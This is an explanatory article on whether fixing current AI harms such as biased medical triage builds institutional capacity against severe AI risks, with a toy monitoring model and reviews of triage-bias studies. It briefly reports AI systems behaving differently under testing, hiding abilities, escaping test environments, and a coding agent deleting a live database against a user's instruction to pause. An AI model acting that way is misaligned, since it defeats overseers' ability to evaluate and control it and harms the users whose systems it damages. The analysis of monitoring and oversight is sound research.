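# Whether working on present-day AI harms builds institutional capacity for later risks

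## The claim and the dispute around it

AI systems already harm people in hospitals, tax offices, hiring departments and social media feeds. Some researchers and campaigners argue that work on these harms helps the victims and also gives institutions the staff, tools, legal powers and habits they would need if AI threatened to cause mass casualties or escaped human control. Others think the worst dangers need separate preparation, and some reject any ranking that puts future catastrophe above present harms.

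For example, in April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from its Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used AI system that flags patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after nurses reported that it was going off too often. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The nurses were right about the volume, but it is less clear whether the alerts were mistaken, because the researchers did not test the model's accuracy and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

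Still, somebody noticed, and somebody had the authority to switch the alerts off. Suppose the tool had instead been a triage system, which ranks patients by urgency, and it had been placing one group of patients too low in the queue. In its simplest form, the claim is that a team that has learned to monitor such a tool, correct it and withhold it until it works may be better prepared for a dangerous general-purpose model than a team that has never withdrawn anything.

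### Terms

*Present-day harm* means damage that AI systems already in use are causing to identifiable people or groups. For example, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, the AI researchers Brauner and Chan (2023) describe how the Dutch tax administration relied on AI-built risk profiles, wrongly accused families of fraud, demanded large repayments and pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty.

*Severe risk* means the possibility of mass casualties, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control involving AI. An AI-run cyberattack that shut down a country's power and payments for weeks would qualify. The threshold is partly a matter of choice. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or less tangible harm on an equivalent scale.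 They gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments carry on as usual. The financial threshold is lower than the death threshold, since one bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so these estimates are not forecasts of a million deaths. When the experts imagined cost-effective countermeasures, they lowered their severity estimates for all 24 risks, but still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five of them and above 5% for every one.

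A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A harm is *tractable* if people can measurably reduce it with known methods and realistic effort, as dentists can with tooth decay.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | The staff, tools, procedures, legal powers and habits that let an institution act on a problem | A fire station, with its crew, engine, drills and right to break down a door |
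| Transfer | Capacity built for one kind of harm proving useful against another | Firefighters cutting drivers out of crashed cars |
| Observability | The ability to see what an AI system is doing, from logs, automated checks and human review | A shop's till records and cameras, and a manager who looks at them |
| Coverage | The share of relevant AI activity that a monitoring system actually watches | Cameras on two of the shop's five aisles |
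| Incident response | The steps from noticing a failure to containing it, investigating it and changing practice | A dairy recalling a bad batch, finding the dirty valve and cleaning it more often |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A nurse catching a wrong dose before the injection |
| Release gate | A check that a model must pass before release or wider use | A driving test |

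In Michigan, the nurses' complaints were a crude form of observability, and pausing the alerts was the containment step of an incident response. A release gate would have come earlier, when the hospital was deciding whether to turn the alerts on.

### How the near-term and long-term division arose

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) starts the history in 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good warned that self-improving machines might leave human intelligence "far behind". After early predictions of human-level machines failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems, and many came to see talk of more ambitious AI as bad for their reputations. The dispute intensified in the 2010s, as deep learning gave narrow AI real uses and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought serious attention to long-term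 risks. In the backlash that followed, Kate Crawford of Microsoft called concern about those risks a distraction from discrimination already present in software, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Baum called the camps "presentists" and "futurists" and noticed that a single principle of equality can lead to either. Someone who applies it to people alive now will object to racial bias in a sentencing tool, while someone who applies it to everyone who might ever live may consider that bias minor compared with a threat to the whole future. Baum wanted the camps to pursue projects that served both, and expected that advocates would often do better to lead with near-term AI, since researchers and officials cared more about it.

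Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh came closer to the claim about capacity in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that people worried about the long term should attend to present issues because the policies and collaborations that develop around those issues "could significantly affect long-term outcomes".

By then the two labels were causing trouble of their own. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found writers who defined "near-term" by when a problem arises and "long-term" by how advanced the technology is, sometimes in the same paper. They separated four dimensions that the labels run together:

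- capabilities: today's AI systems, or much more advanced ones
- impacts: effects on society now, or far in the future
- certainty: problems that people understand fairly well, or speculative ones
- extremity: problems of every size, or only the very large

Each is a spectrum, and a problem can sit at the near end of one and the far end of another. For instance, algorithms already in use could entrench inequality for generations, a distant impact of present capabilities. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers who sorted themselves into two camps would neglect such cases and misread each other. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, had answered Bostrom, for example, by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. They actually disagreed about how important and how tractable early work on the problem was.

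The distinction between near-term and long-term AI risks has shifted since 2020. If experts see a real chance of catastrophe before 2030, "long-term" is a poor name for that risk, and more extreme harms are no longer necessarily more distant. It makes more sense to classify harms by whether they are already happening and how large they could become.

Research on AI safety (broadly, the control of powerful systems) and AI ethics (fairness, accountability and social effects) is still largely separate. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language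 model to classify 3,555 papers, checked a subset by hand, and labelled 95.4% as "disengagement". That category includes any paper about a fairness measure that never mentions loss of control, so the high figure doesn't necessarily reflect hostility.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found both fields working on auditing, transparency and governance. But none of the 59 papers that seriously joined the two fields' problems dealt with robustness against adversarial attack, which a fifth of the disengaged papers covered. The fields seem to share institutional methods more than technical ones. This mildly supports the claim about institutional capacity, though what researchers publish is weak evidence of what a regulator or a hospital can do.

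### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, looked for a way to make policy while the camps still disagreed. They borrowed an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. It suits cases where the underlying disagreement will not end soon and a practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

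For AI, they proposed four areas: norms for research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, protection of public debate against AI-enabled disinformation, and limits on opaque systems that steer people's behaviour. Two people might vote for the same disinformation bill for different reasons, one fearing for the next election and the other fearing that a society unable to agree on facts could not respond to a much larger AI crisis.

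Stix and Maas cite two precedents. Nanotechnology researchers fell into a public feud in 2003 and, in their view, missed a chance to promote responsible development together. The scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s united behind concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty.

Stix and Maas acknowledge the drawbacks of such an agreement. It may break once AI changes in a way that matters to only one party. It is also a stopgap, and it can cut short a debate that would have led both parties to a better policy. If they agree only on something as loose as "responsible AI", they give up that debate without getting a policy.

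Two groups can have good reasons to back the same measure even if it works for only one of them. A law requiring labels on AI-generated images, for example, might reduce confusion at election time but do nothing about larger, later risks. Shared support makes a policy easier to pass, but the resulting institution's capacity to handle both problems depends on what its staff can observe and do.

### The positions

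Brauner and Chan argue that work on present AI harms and work on later risks complement each other. Both had volunteered on the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and they wrote in TIME to answer its critics. They argue that present harms and future disasters have common causes: developers do not know how to build systems that reliably behave as intended, and competition rewards firms for skipping safety checks. Their example is a health-care algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them, though nobody had intended it to.

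Brauner and Chan derive a common programme from these causes: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social effects. Auditing best supports the capacity argument. Auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan think they could also catch systems that subvert human control or replicate on their own. But problems with the same causes may still need different remedies. An engineer who repairs the health-care algorithm by choosing a better measure of need will learn very little from that about containing a system that copies itself. Brauner and Chan concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

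Three law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), make a similar argument about legislation in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Once a law on present harms exists, lawmakers can amend it to meet new threats. If that law requires the government to screen models before release, officials are also more likely to spot a dangerous one. Their best example is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. Testers looking for toxic output can also learn how easily someone can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. Fear of catastrophe can in turn bring votes and money to rules against present harms such as discrimination. These mechanisms are plausible, but Tokson and colleagues give no case in which a rule written for one kind of harm later helped address the other.

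AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, wants present harms to come first. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but object to how these are weighed by longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. Even a small chance of extinction outweighs any present injustice when it is multiplied by a nearly endless number of future people, yet the chance itself comes from polling experts about something that has never happened. Loi and colleagues allow that accountability work and long-term safety research could inform each other in theory. In their view this "breaks down" once one side treats extinction as categorically more important, because a framework built to override every other concern leaves no room for compromise.

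AlgorithmWatch proposes rights impact assessments, research on particular local uses of AI, and investigations of the people affected. Its paper ends with the hope that today's decisions will leave behind "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives", which is a strong claim about capacity. AlgorithmWatch and the people it criticises may disagree less on this point than its paper's tone suggests.

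Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, argue that extreme risks need their own measures, partly for technical reasons. Tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, and an advanced system may behave differently when tested. They therefore put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay within acceptable limits. They want strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. They also want governments to be ready to license development, halt it, and demand security that can withstand state-backed hackers. A hospital that fixes a triage tool gets no practice at most of these measures.

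The positions overlap more than they appear to, since one can believe that work on ongoing harms and work on emerging risks share a foundation and also that the foundation is not enough. Bengio and colleagues write that the choice between the two is "not a question of either/or", and they borrow the safety case from aviation, medical devices and defence software. Jan Brauner signed both this paper and the TIME article.

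*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They reject both the idea that superintelligence will sweep institutions aside and the habit of assuming that technology must adapt to institutions as they are. If AI speeds up drug discovery and clinical trials become the bottleneck, for example, they want people to ask how to improve the trials.

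Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad set of defences and consider resilience, roughly society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, the most neglected of them. This partly supports the claim, because resilience is useful against many kinds of harm. But if institutions need serious reform, more practice with today's procedures could strengthen habits that should be dropped.

Much of the disagreement between these groups is about priority, but whether present-day work is worth doing for its own sake is a separate question from whether it also prepares institutions for severe risks. The dispute examined here is only about preparation. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes what happens if people define AI safety only as the prevention of future catastrophe: researchers can then justify work on present systems as safety work only by showing that it reduces catastrophic risk. That test is a poor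 fit for work such as correcting a triage tool, because a patient who gets timely care as a result is better off whatever frontier models do later, and the correction needs no further defence. But the benefit to that patient is not evidence that the hospital, or the agency that regulates it, could recognise a dangerous frontier model and keep it from release.

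## What has to hold for capacity to carry over

For work on a present-day harm, such as correcting a biased triage tool, to help against a severe risk, four things have to be true:

1. People can reduce the present-day harm. This is false if the measured harm stays the same after a serious, well-funded effort.
2. Reducing it leaves lasting capacity. This is false if the staff leave, the tools fall out of use or the legal powers lapse once the project ends.
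3. The capacity fits the severe case. This is false if experienced staff do no better than newcomers in a realistic exercise, such as one in which a model evades its controls.
4. Someone applies it there in time. This is false if the people with the capacity never hear of the dangerous system, have no authority over it, or reach it after the damage.

Each step needs its own evidence. If a hospital narrows the gap in waiting times between two groups of patients, that supports only the first step. Brauner and Chan's point about auditors and Tokson and colleagues' point about red-teaming both concern the third step, and both rely on the similarity between looking for one kind of fault and looking for another.

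The third step can also hold for one part of an institution's capacity and fail for another. A regulator's legal power to demand a company's records is useful whatever the records contain, but a statistical test that compares waiting times across ethnic groups can't show whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

Evidence for even the first step is limited. Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* expected countermeasures to reduce severity by only about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and the study did not ask them which countermeasures would work or how tractable each risk was.

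### A simple model

Some arithmetic helps with the third and fourth steps. The model here is this reference's own illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It gives the chance that an institution stops a harmful event as

c × s × e × a

where

- c is coverage, the chance that monitoring watches the activity at all
- s is the chance that monitoring flags a harmful event it is watching
- e is the chance that someone escalates the flag to a person with authority
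- a is the chance that this person can halt the activity in time

Each chance is conditional on the step before, so e applies only to events that monitoring has already flagged. Safety engineers would call this a small event tree, a diagram of what can follow from an initial event.

Suppose a company has sold a chatbot for years. It logs nearly all customer conversations, its filters are decent, and its staff know whom to call. Its researchers then start running an unreleased agent on internal servers. The logs cover a fifth of what the agent does, the filters are designed to catch the wrong things, and nobody has decided whom to call at night. The company can still switch off the agent as easily as the chatbot.

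| Setting | c | s | e | a | Chance of stopping the event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mature product | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| New setting | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.054 |
| New setting, better filters | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| New setting, wider coverage | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.243 |

The company has kept all of its ability to halt the activity and three-quarters of its skill at flagging, but its chance of stopping the event has fallen more than tenfold. Better filters would barely help, because with coverage at 0.2, that chance cannot exceed 0.2 even if everything else works perfectly.

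Doubling any term in the formula doubles the result, so coverage matters most in this example only because it has the furthest to rise. If the company also fixed its escalation, raising e to 0.9 along with c, the result would be 0.44, still lower than its result with the chatbot.

The example optimistically assumes that the company can widen coverage without making anything else worse. But when harmful events are rare, watching more activity also produces more false alarms, and tired staff may stop escalating alarms. The model also leaves out release gates, which can prevent an event instead of interrupting it.

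### How severe risks may differ from frequent harms

In the example, the chances fell simply because the setting was new. Severe risks may have features that push them down further.

A hospital can check a triage tool against thousands of past patients, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. People who design a detector for such catastrophes have to guess at the warning signs, which lowers s. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that public databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute, because many depend on voluntary reports and may favour the events that attracted most attention. Many safeguards for frontier models are also too new to have a record in real use. It would therefore be hard to replace the invented numbers above with real ones.

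Concealment lowers s too, and it can lower c. Unlike a biased triage tool, a criminal using a model will try to avoid detection, either by looking like an ordinary customer or by moving to a model that nobody monitors. Models themselves may also pose this problem. Ziosi and colleagues warn that more capable systems might undermine the accuracy of the tests meant to assess them, particularly when they act as agents.

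Speed mainly lowers a, because an agent can finish a damaging action before anyone has read the alert. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based forum, describes how, in July 2025, an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database even though the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. After the deletion, the platform sensibly separated its development databases from its live ones.

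Irreversibility also lowers a by bringing the deadline forward. Switching off a triage tool after it has misjudged fifty patients still protects later patients, but if the harm is a lasting loss of human control, a late halt doesn't help. There is also no second attempt, so an institution with a 0.58 chance of stopping each of three independent, irreversible events would stop all three only about one time in five.

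Finally, some of the danger may come before release, which monitoring built for customers does not cover. This lowers c. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that there may be few rules for such use. In 2026, models under test got out of their test environments and affected real systems.

Not all of these features apply to every severe risk. According to the study of 272 experts, cybercrime has precedents on which an estimate can partly be based, but misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, has none. A security team that deals with small AI-assisted attacks every week gets some practice for a large one. It is much harder to name an everyday harm that gives practice for a model hiding its abilities from its developer.

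### Standards written for narrow AI

Organisations that manage present-day AI harms often follow formal risk standards, but these may not carry over to later risks. Ziosi and colleagues find that existing international standards for AI risk mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks.

The first step in risk management is to define what a system is for, who will use it and where its boundaries lie. This is manageable for a triage tool, which ranks patients in certain departments for certain staff. It is harder for a frontier model, which has no such list of uses. The developer also has to consider foreseeable misuse, and methods for doing this are still immature. Other firms may also adapt the model and build it into products that the developer never sees.

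The next difficulty is deciding how much risk to accept. Safety engineers usually combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require additional safeguards once a model can perform some dangerous task well enough. Such a threshold can show that harm is possible but not how likely it is, since that also depends on who has access to the model and what they want to do with it.

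Capacity can fail to carry over in either direction. Ziosi and colleagues note that capability thresholds are poorly suited to harms such as violations of fundamental rights, which cannot be detected from a model's performance alone. A team whose experience is with frontier models could therefore miss a discriminatory triage tool, just as a hospital's risk manager could miss a dangerous model.

Even so, much of existing risk management carries over. The basic sequence of planning, then identifying, analysing, evaluating and reducing risks, still makes sense, and researchers have begun to adapt techniques from aerospace and nuclear safety. They can draw event trees for AI accidents, but they have little data for estimating the probability of each branch.

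Ziosi and colleagues also sort their open problems by type, which gives a rough guide to where experience with present-day harms should help. It should help with the problems they treat as failures to carry out what people already broadly agree on, including how to involve affected people and how to keep outside assessors independent of the company they assess. More practice with established risk management is unlikely to solve the problems they treat as a mismatch with it, including how to identify events that have never happened and how to tie acceptable risk to actual harm.

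### Which capabilities serve which risks

The World Internet Conference report offers a more direct, though still rough, test of fit. Its writers used public information up to the end of August 2026 to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, with 22 main indicators. They then matched selected indicators to five groups of risk. For catastrophic and existential risks they listed five capabilities:

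| Capability listed for catastrophic risks | Also listed for | Share of the 24 countries with fairly stable arrangements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research and risk modelling | No other group | Nearly half |
| Red-teaming and safety audits | Misuse and crime | Under 40% |
| Limits on deployment and permissions | Misuse and crime | About a fifth |
| Independent verification | Critical systems | Over 40% |
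| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Misuse and crime | Under 30% |

Misuse and crime, which covers fraud and cyberattacks, shares three of the five capabilities. Critical systems, which includes AI in health care, shares one. Information integrity, which includes disinformation, shares none. Its listed capabilities are disclosure, certification and dispute resolution, public participation and literacy, and work on international standards. Data-protection enforcement falls under an indicator that has no matching risk in the table.

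Read literally, this weakens the claim, because work on biased triage would build one relevant capability and work on disinformation would build none. But the writers listed only selected indicators and added that one capability may help with several risks. For example, they listed incident reporting for misuse but not for catastrophic risks, where it would surely also help somewhat. The matches are also the writers' own judgment of what each risk demands. The writers did not look for cases in which a country had used a capability built for one risk against another.

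The table better supports the narrower claim that work against misuse probably carries over more readily than work on the accuracy of public information, which agrees with what the precedents for cybercrime suggest. The same report also recommends making quick containment the priority when harm is frequent and localised. When harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it instead prioritises testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keeping the means of shutting the system down. An institution could become very good at quick containment without ever having run such a test.

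Whether capacity carries over also depends on who holds it. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, safeguards that developers build into a model can in principle reduce many risks at once, while measures by the organisations that deploy it would be too late or too small to prevent the most severe harms. The experience a hospital gains from deploying AI, for example, may have to reach a developer or a regulator before it is useful against a severe risk.

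### When harms accumulate

In the argument so far, work on present-day harms helps only as practice for later risks. Another argument is that reducing those harms prevents catastrophe directly, which would make most of the four steps unnecessary.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to human extinction or to a decline from which humanity could not recover. In the decisive kind, an abrupt, large-scale event does the damage. The standard example is a superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do it. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions interact and gradually weaken a society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which emissions that seem minor individually add up to a major problem.

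Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040, called MISTER after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated close to 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on how to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

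If the accumulative account of catastrophe is right, an official who reduces disinformation in 2026 is removing part of the cause, and no capacity has to carry over to later risks. The argument then depends only on that account and the first of the four steps.

That account holds only if damage outpaces repair. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI-related disruptions reduce a society's resilience by five points a year and that it rebuilds three, for a net loss of two. Cutting the disruptions by a fifth halves that loss, and cutting them by two-fifths ends it, so even modest work on present-day harms could matter a great deal. But if the society can rebuild six points a year, the damage doesn't accumulate, so the same cuts still spare people harm but there is no collapse for them to prevent.

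Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Kasirzadeh presents MISTER as a thought experiment, calls for simulations to test it, and doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie. To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread fast, but weaker evidence that societies can't recover from them, since most of the disrupted economies recovered.

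Experts take seriously the possibility that familiar problems could cause very large harm. The experts in the study of 24 risks put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI systems that inadvertently spread false information at 12.8%, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. This fits the accumulative view but does not confirm it, because the experts were not judging Kasirzadeh's mechanism and their definition of catastrophe included financial losses from which a society could recover.

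The trigger in the scenario also weakens the argument. Kasirzadeh writes that once a society is fragile enough, a modest disturbance could bring it down, but an attack on the power grids of three continents is not modest and would be a severe risk in its own right. Less disinformation beforehand might help people cope with the blackout, but someone would still have to prevent or contain the attack, and it remains an open question whether they would have the capacity to do so.

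Kasirzadeh argues that the two routes call for different kinds of institution. Decisive risks call for centralised control of advanced AI, similar to the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track threats to the whole banking system. Existing regulators could be the members of such a network. But if the health regulator looks only at hospitals and the privacy regulator only at data, neither will notice when problems in the two areas make each other worse.

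Kasirzadeh also accepts that not every social harm could contribute to an existential catastrophe. Disinformation and privacy abuse clearly fit the scenario. Biased triage fits more loosely, as one of many kinds of unjust automated decisions that could erode trust in institutions, and correcting one hospital's tool would prevent very few of those decisions.

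## Biased medical triage: how it is found and corrected

Many emergency departments triage patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to level 5, for patients who can wait. General practices also triage patients, increasingly from online forms. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients in England submitted 8.3 million online consultations in October 2025, three times as many as two years earlier. Not all of these systems use AI, but those that do can under-triage patients, rating them as less urgent than they are, or over-triage them, rating them as more urgent, which takes staff away from other patients.

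Bias can enter a triage system when a developer trains it to predict the wrong thing or uses skewed training data. Alamoudi and colleagues warn that a system tuned mostly on younger, white or majority-language patients could underrate people who describe their symptoms differently. Language models also learn associations between groups and illnesses from text. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4, asked to describe a case of the inflammatory disease sarcoidosis, made the patient Black 97% of the time.

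### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The best-documented case is the health-care algorithm that Brauner and Chan mention, which used spending as a stand-in for medical need. American health systems used it to choose patients with complex illnesses for care programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments, rather than for triage in the strict sense.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with their diagnoses, test results and bills. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

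The algorithm predicted patients' medical costs for the next year without using race, and it was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of poorer access to care and lower trust in the health system, among other reasons. Predicted costs therefore understated how ill Black patients were relative to white patients, and a vendor who checked only the cost predictions would have found nothing wrong.

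To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used illnesses that a real algorithm would have to predict. The researchers also trained new algorithms on the same data, changing only the target. The Black share of the top group was 14.1% for the algorithm that predicted cost and 26.7% for the one that predicted chronic illness.

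Human review did little to correct the bias. Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while enrolling those with the most predicted chronic illness would have given 29.2%.

The researchers then contacted the vendor, Optum, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and Optum then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

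It is unclear whether the fix benefited any patient. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote only that they aimed to include the improvements in a future version. There appears to be no public confirmation that Optum deployed the fix, or that anyone measured the gap again in hospitals using the product. Although Optum cooperated with the researchers, it called their conclusion "misleading" while thanking them in a 2019 news report archived by the AI Incident Database. New York regulators told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it, as Fox 5 New York reported in *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

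The testing method did spread. In 2020 the consulting firm Milliman applied the same definition of bias to two of its own models for Medicare patients and reported finding none. A vendor's test of its own product is weak evidence that the product is fair, but this one shows that a second company had learned to run the test.

### Changing only the patient's race or sex

Researchers without access to a vendor's data can use a counterfactual test, which asks whether a model would have given a different answer if the same patient had belonged to another group. Lee and colleagues ran one as follows:

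1. They took the records of real emergency patients, including the main complaint and vital signs.
2. They wrote 12 versions of each record, covering two sexes and six racial categories, and left every clinical fact alone.
3. They asked each model for an urgency level from 1 to 5, with its randomness setting at zero.
4. They compared the answers for the same patient and used statistical tests to check whether any differences were too consistent to be chance.

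The researchers started with 205 patients and dropped those whose data were mostly missing, which left 2,280 scenarios. The seven models were Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and o3-mini. All seven came out in 2024 or early 2025, so they were already old when the study appeared in June 2026.

Race significantly affected the answers of five of the seven models. The effect was tiny in Llama, where average urgency differed by at most 0.06 of a level between groups. It was much larger in GPT-4o mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average urgency level of 2.38 and white men 3.05 (lower numbers mean higher priority). Three models gave white men the lowest average priority, in one case tied with Asian men. The paper describes bias as present in all the models, but its results show no significant effect of race or sex for Gemini 2.0 Flash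 or o3-mini.

Omar and colleagues (2025) had already run a much larger version of this test, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026). They gave 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, to nine language models, none newer than early 2025. They collected over 1.7 million outputs, or about six from each model for each version of a case. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced scans more often for patients labelled as rich.

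These results suggest that AI does not always give minority patients lower priority. Lee and colleagues suspect that safety training may have overcorrected the models, though they could not test this. Higher priority can also do harm, since a patient may undergo an unnecessary invasive procedure while somebody sicker waits.

The counterfactual test is easy to run and isolates the effect of a label very well, but it misses any bias that doesn't depend on the label. The Optum algorithm would have passed because it did not use race, so changing a patient's race could not change its output. Finding that bias required data on how ill the patients actually were. The test also assumes that the right answer is the same for every version of a record, which is reasonable for race in most emergencies but less so for sex, which can be medically relevant. And adding the word "Black" to a record doesn't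 capture differences in how people describe pain or how much of their history a nurse has written down.

### When the tool is wrong for everyone

A triage tool can treat all groups alike and still be dangerous. On a larger set of hospital records, Lee and colleagues found that o3-mini, one of the two models without significant bias, rated 43% of patients as less urgent than the triage nurses did, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. The nurses will have been wrong in some cases, but a hospital that chose between o3-mini and GPT-4o only on fairness could end up with the one that misses urgent patients more often.

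The most prominent triage study of 2026 was mainly about this kind of error. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of OpenAI's chatbot that gives health advice to the public. Testing began two days after the product's launch on 7 January, when it ran on GPT-5 mini. Doctors wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as blood tests. The researchers submitted these 60 descriptions in 16 versions each, varying the patient's race, sex and obstacles to care, and whether the description included a misleading remark about the symptoms. Each of the 960 responses was on a four-level scale, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

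The tool under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%). All 64 responses came from four descriptions of only two patients, one with worsening asthma and the other with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the tool did not under-triage in any of 128 responses.

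The study found no significant effect of race or sex, but this does not show that the tool was fair. It under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about 8 percentage points lower for Black patients to 14 points higher. In the ketoacidosis case with blood tests, it under-triaged four of the eight versions with a Black patient and one of the eight with a white patient, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that the data do not allow definitive conclusions about equity.

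Changing one detail at a time also exposed a failure unrelated to demographics. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the tool showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms. When the researchers added normal test results, the tool showed the banner in none of the 16 responses, although the patient was in just as much danger.

OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold", and the company told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. In the study, ChatGPT could not ask such questions and had to answer with one of four letters.

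Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this mattered. They gave the same 60 descriptions to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sometimes in the original wording and sometimes rewritten as a patient might write them, with the same facts. They also varied whether the model had to choose a letter or could answer in its own words.

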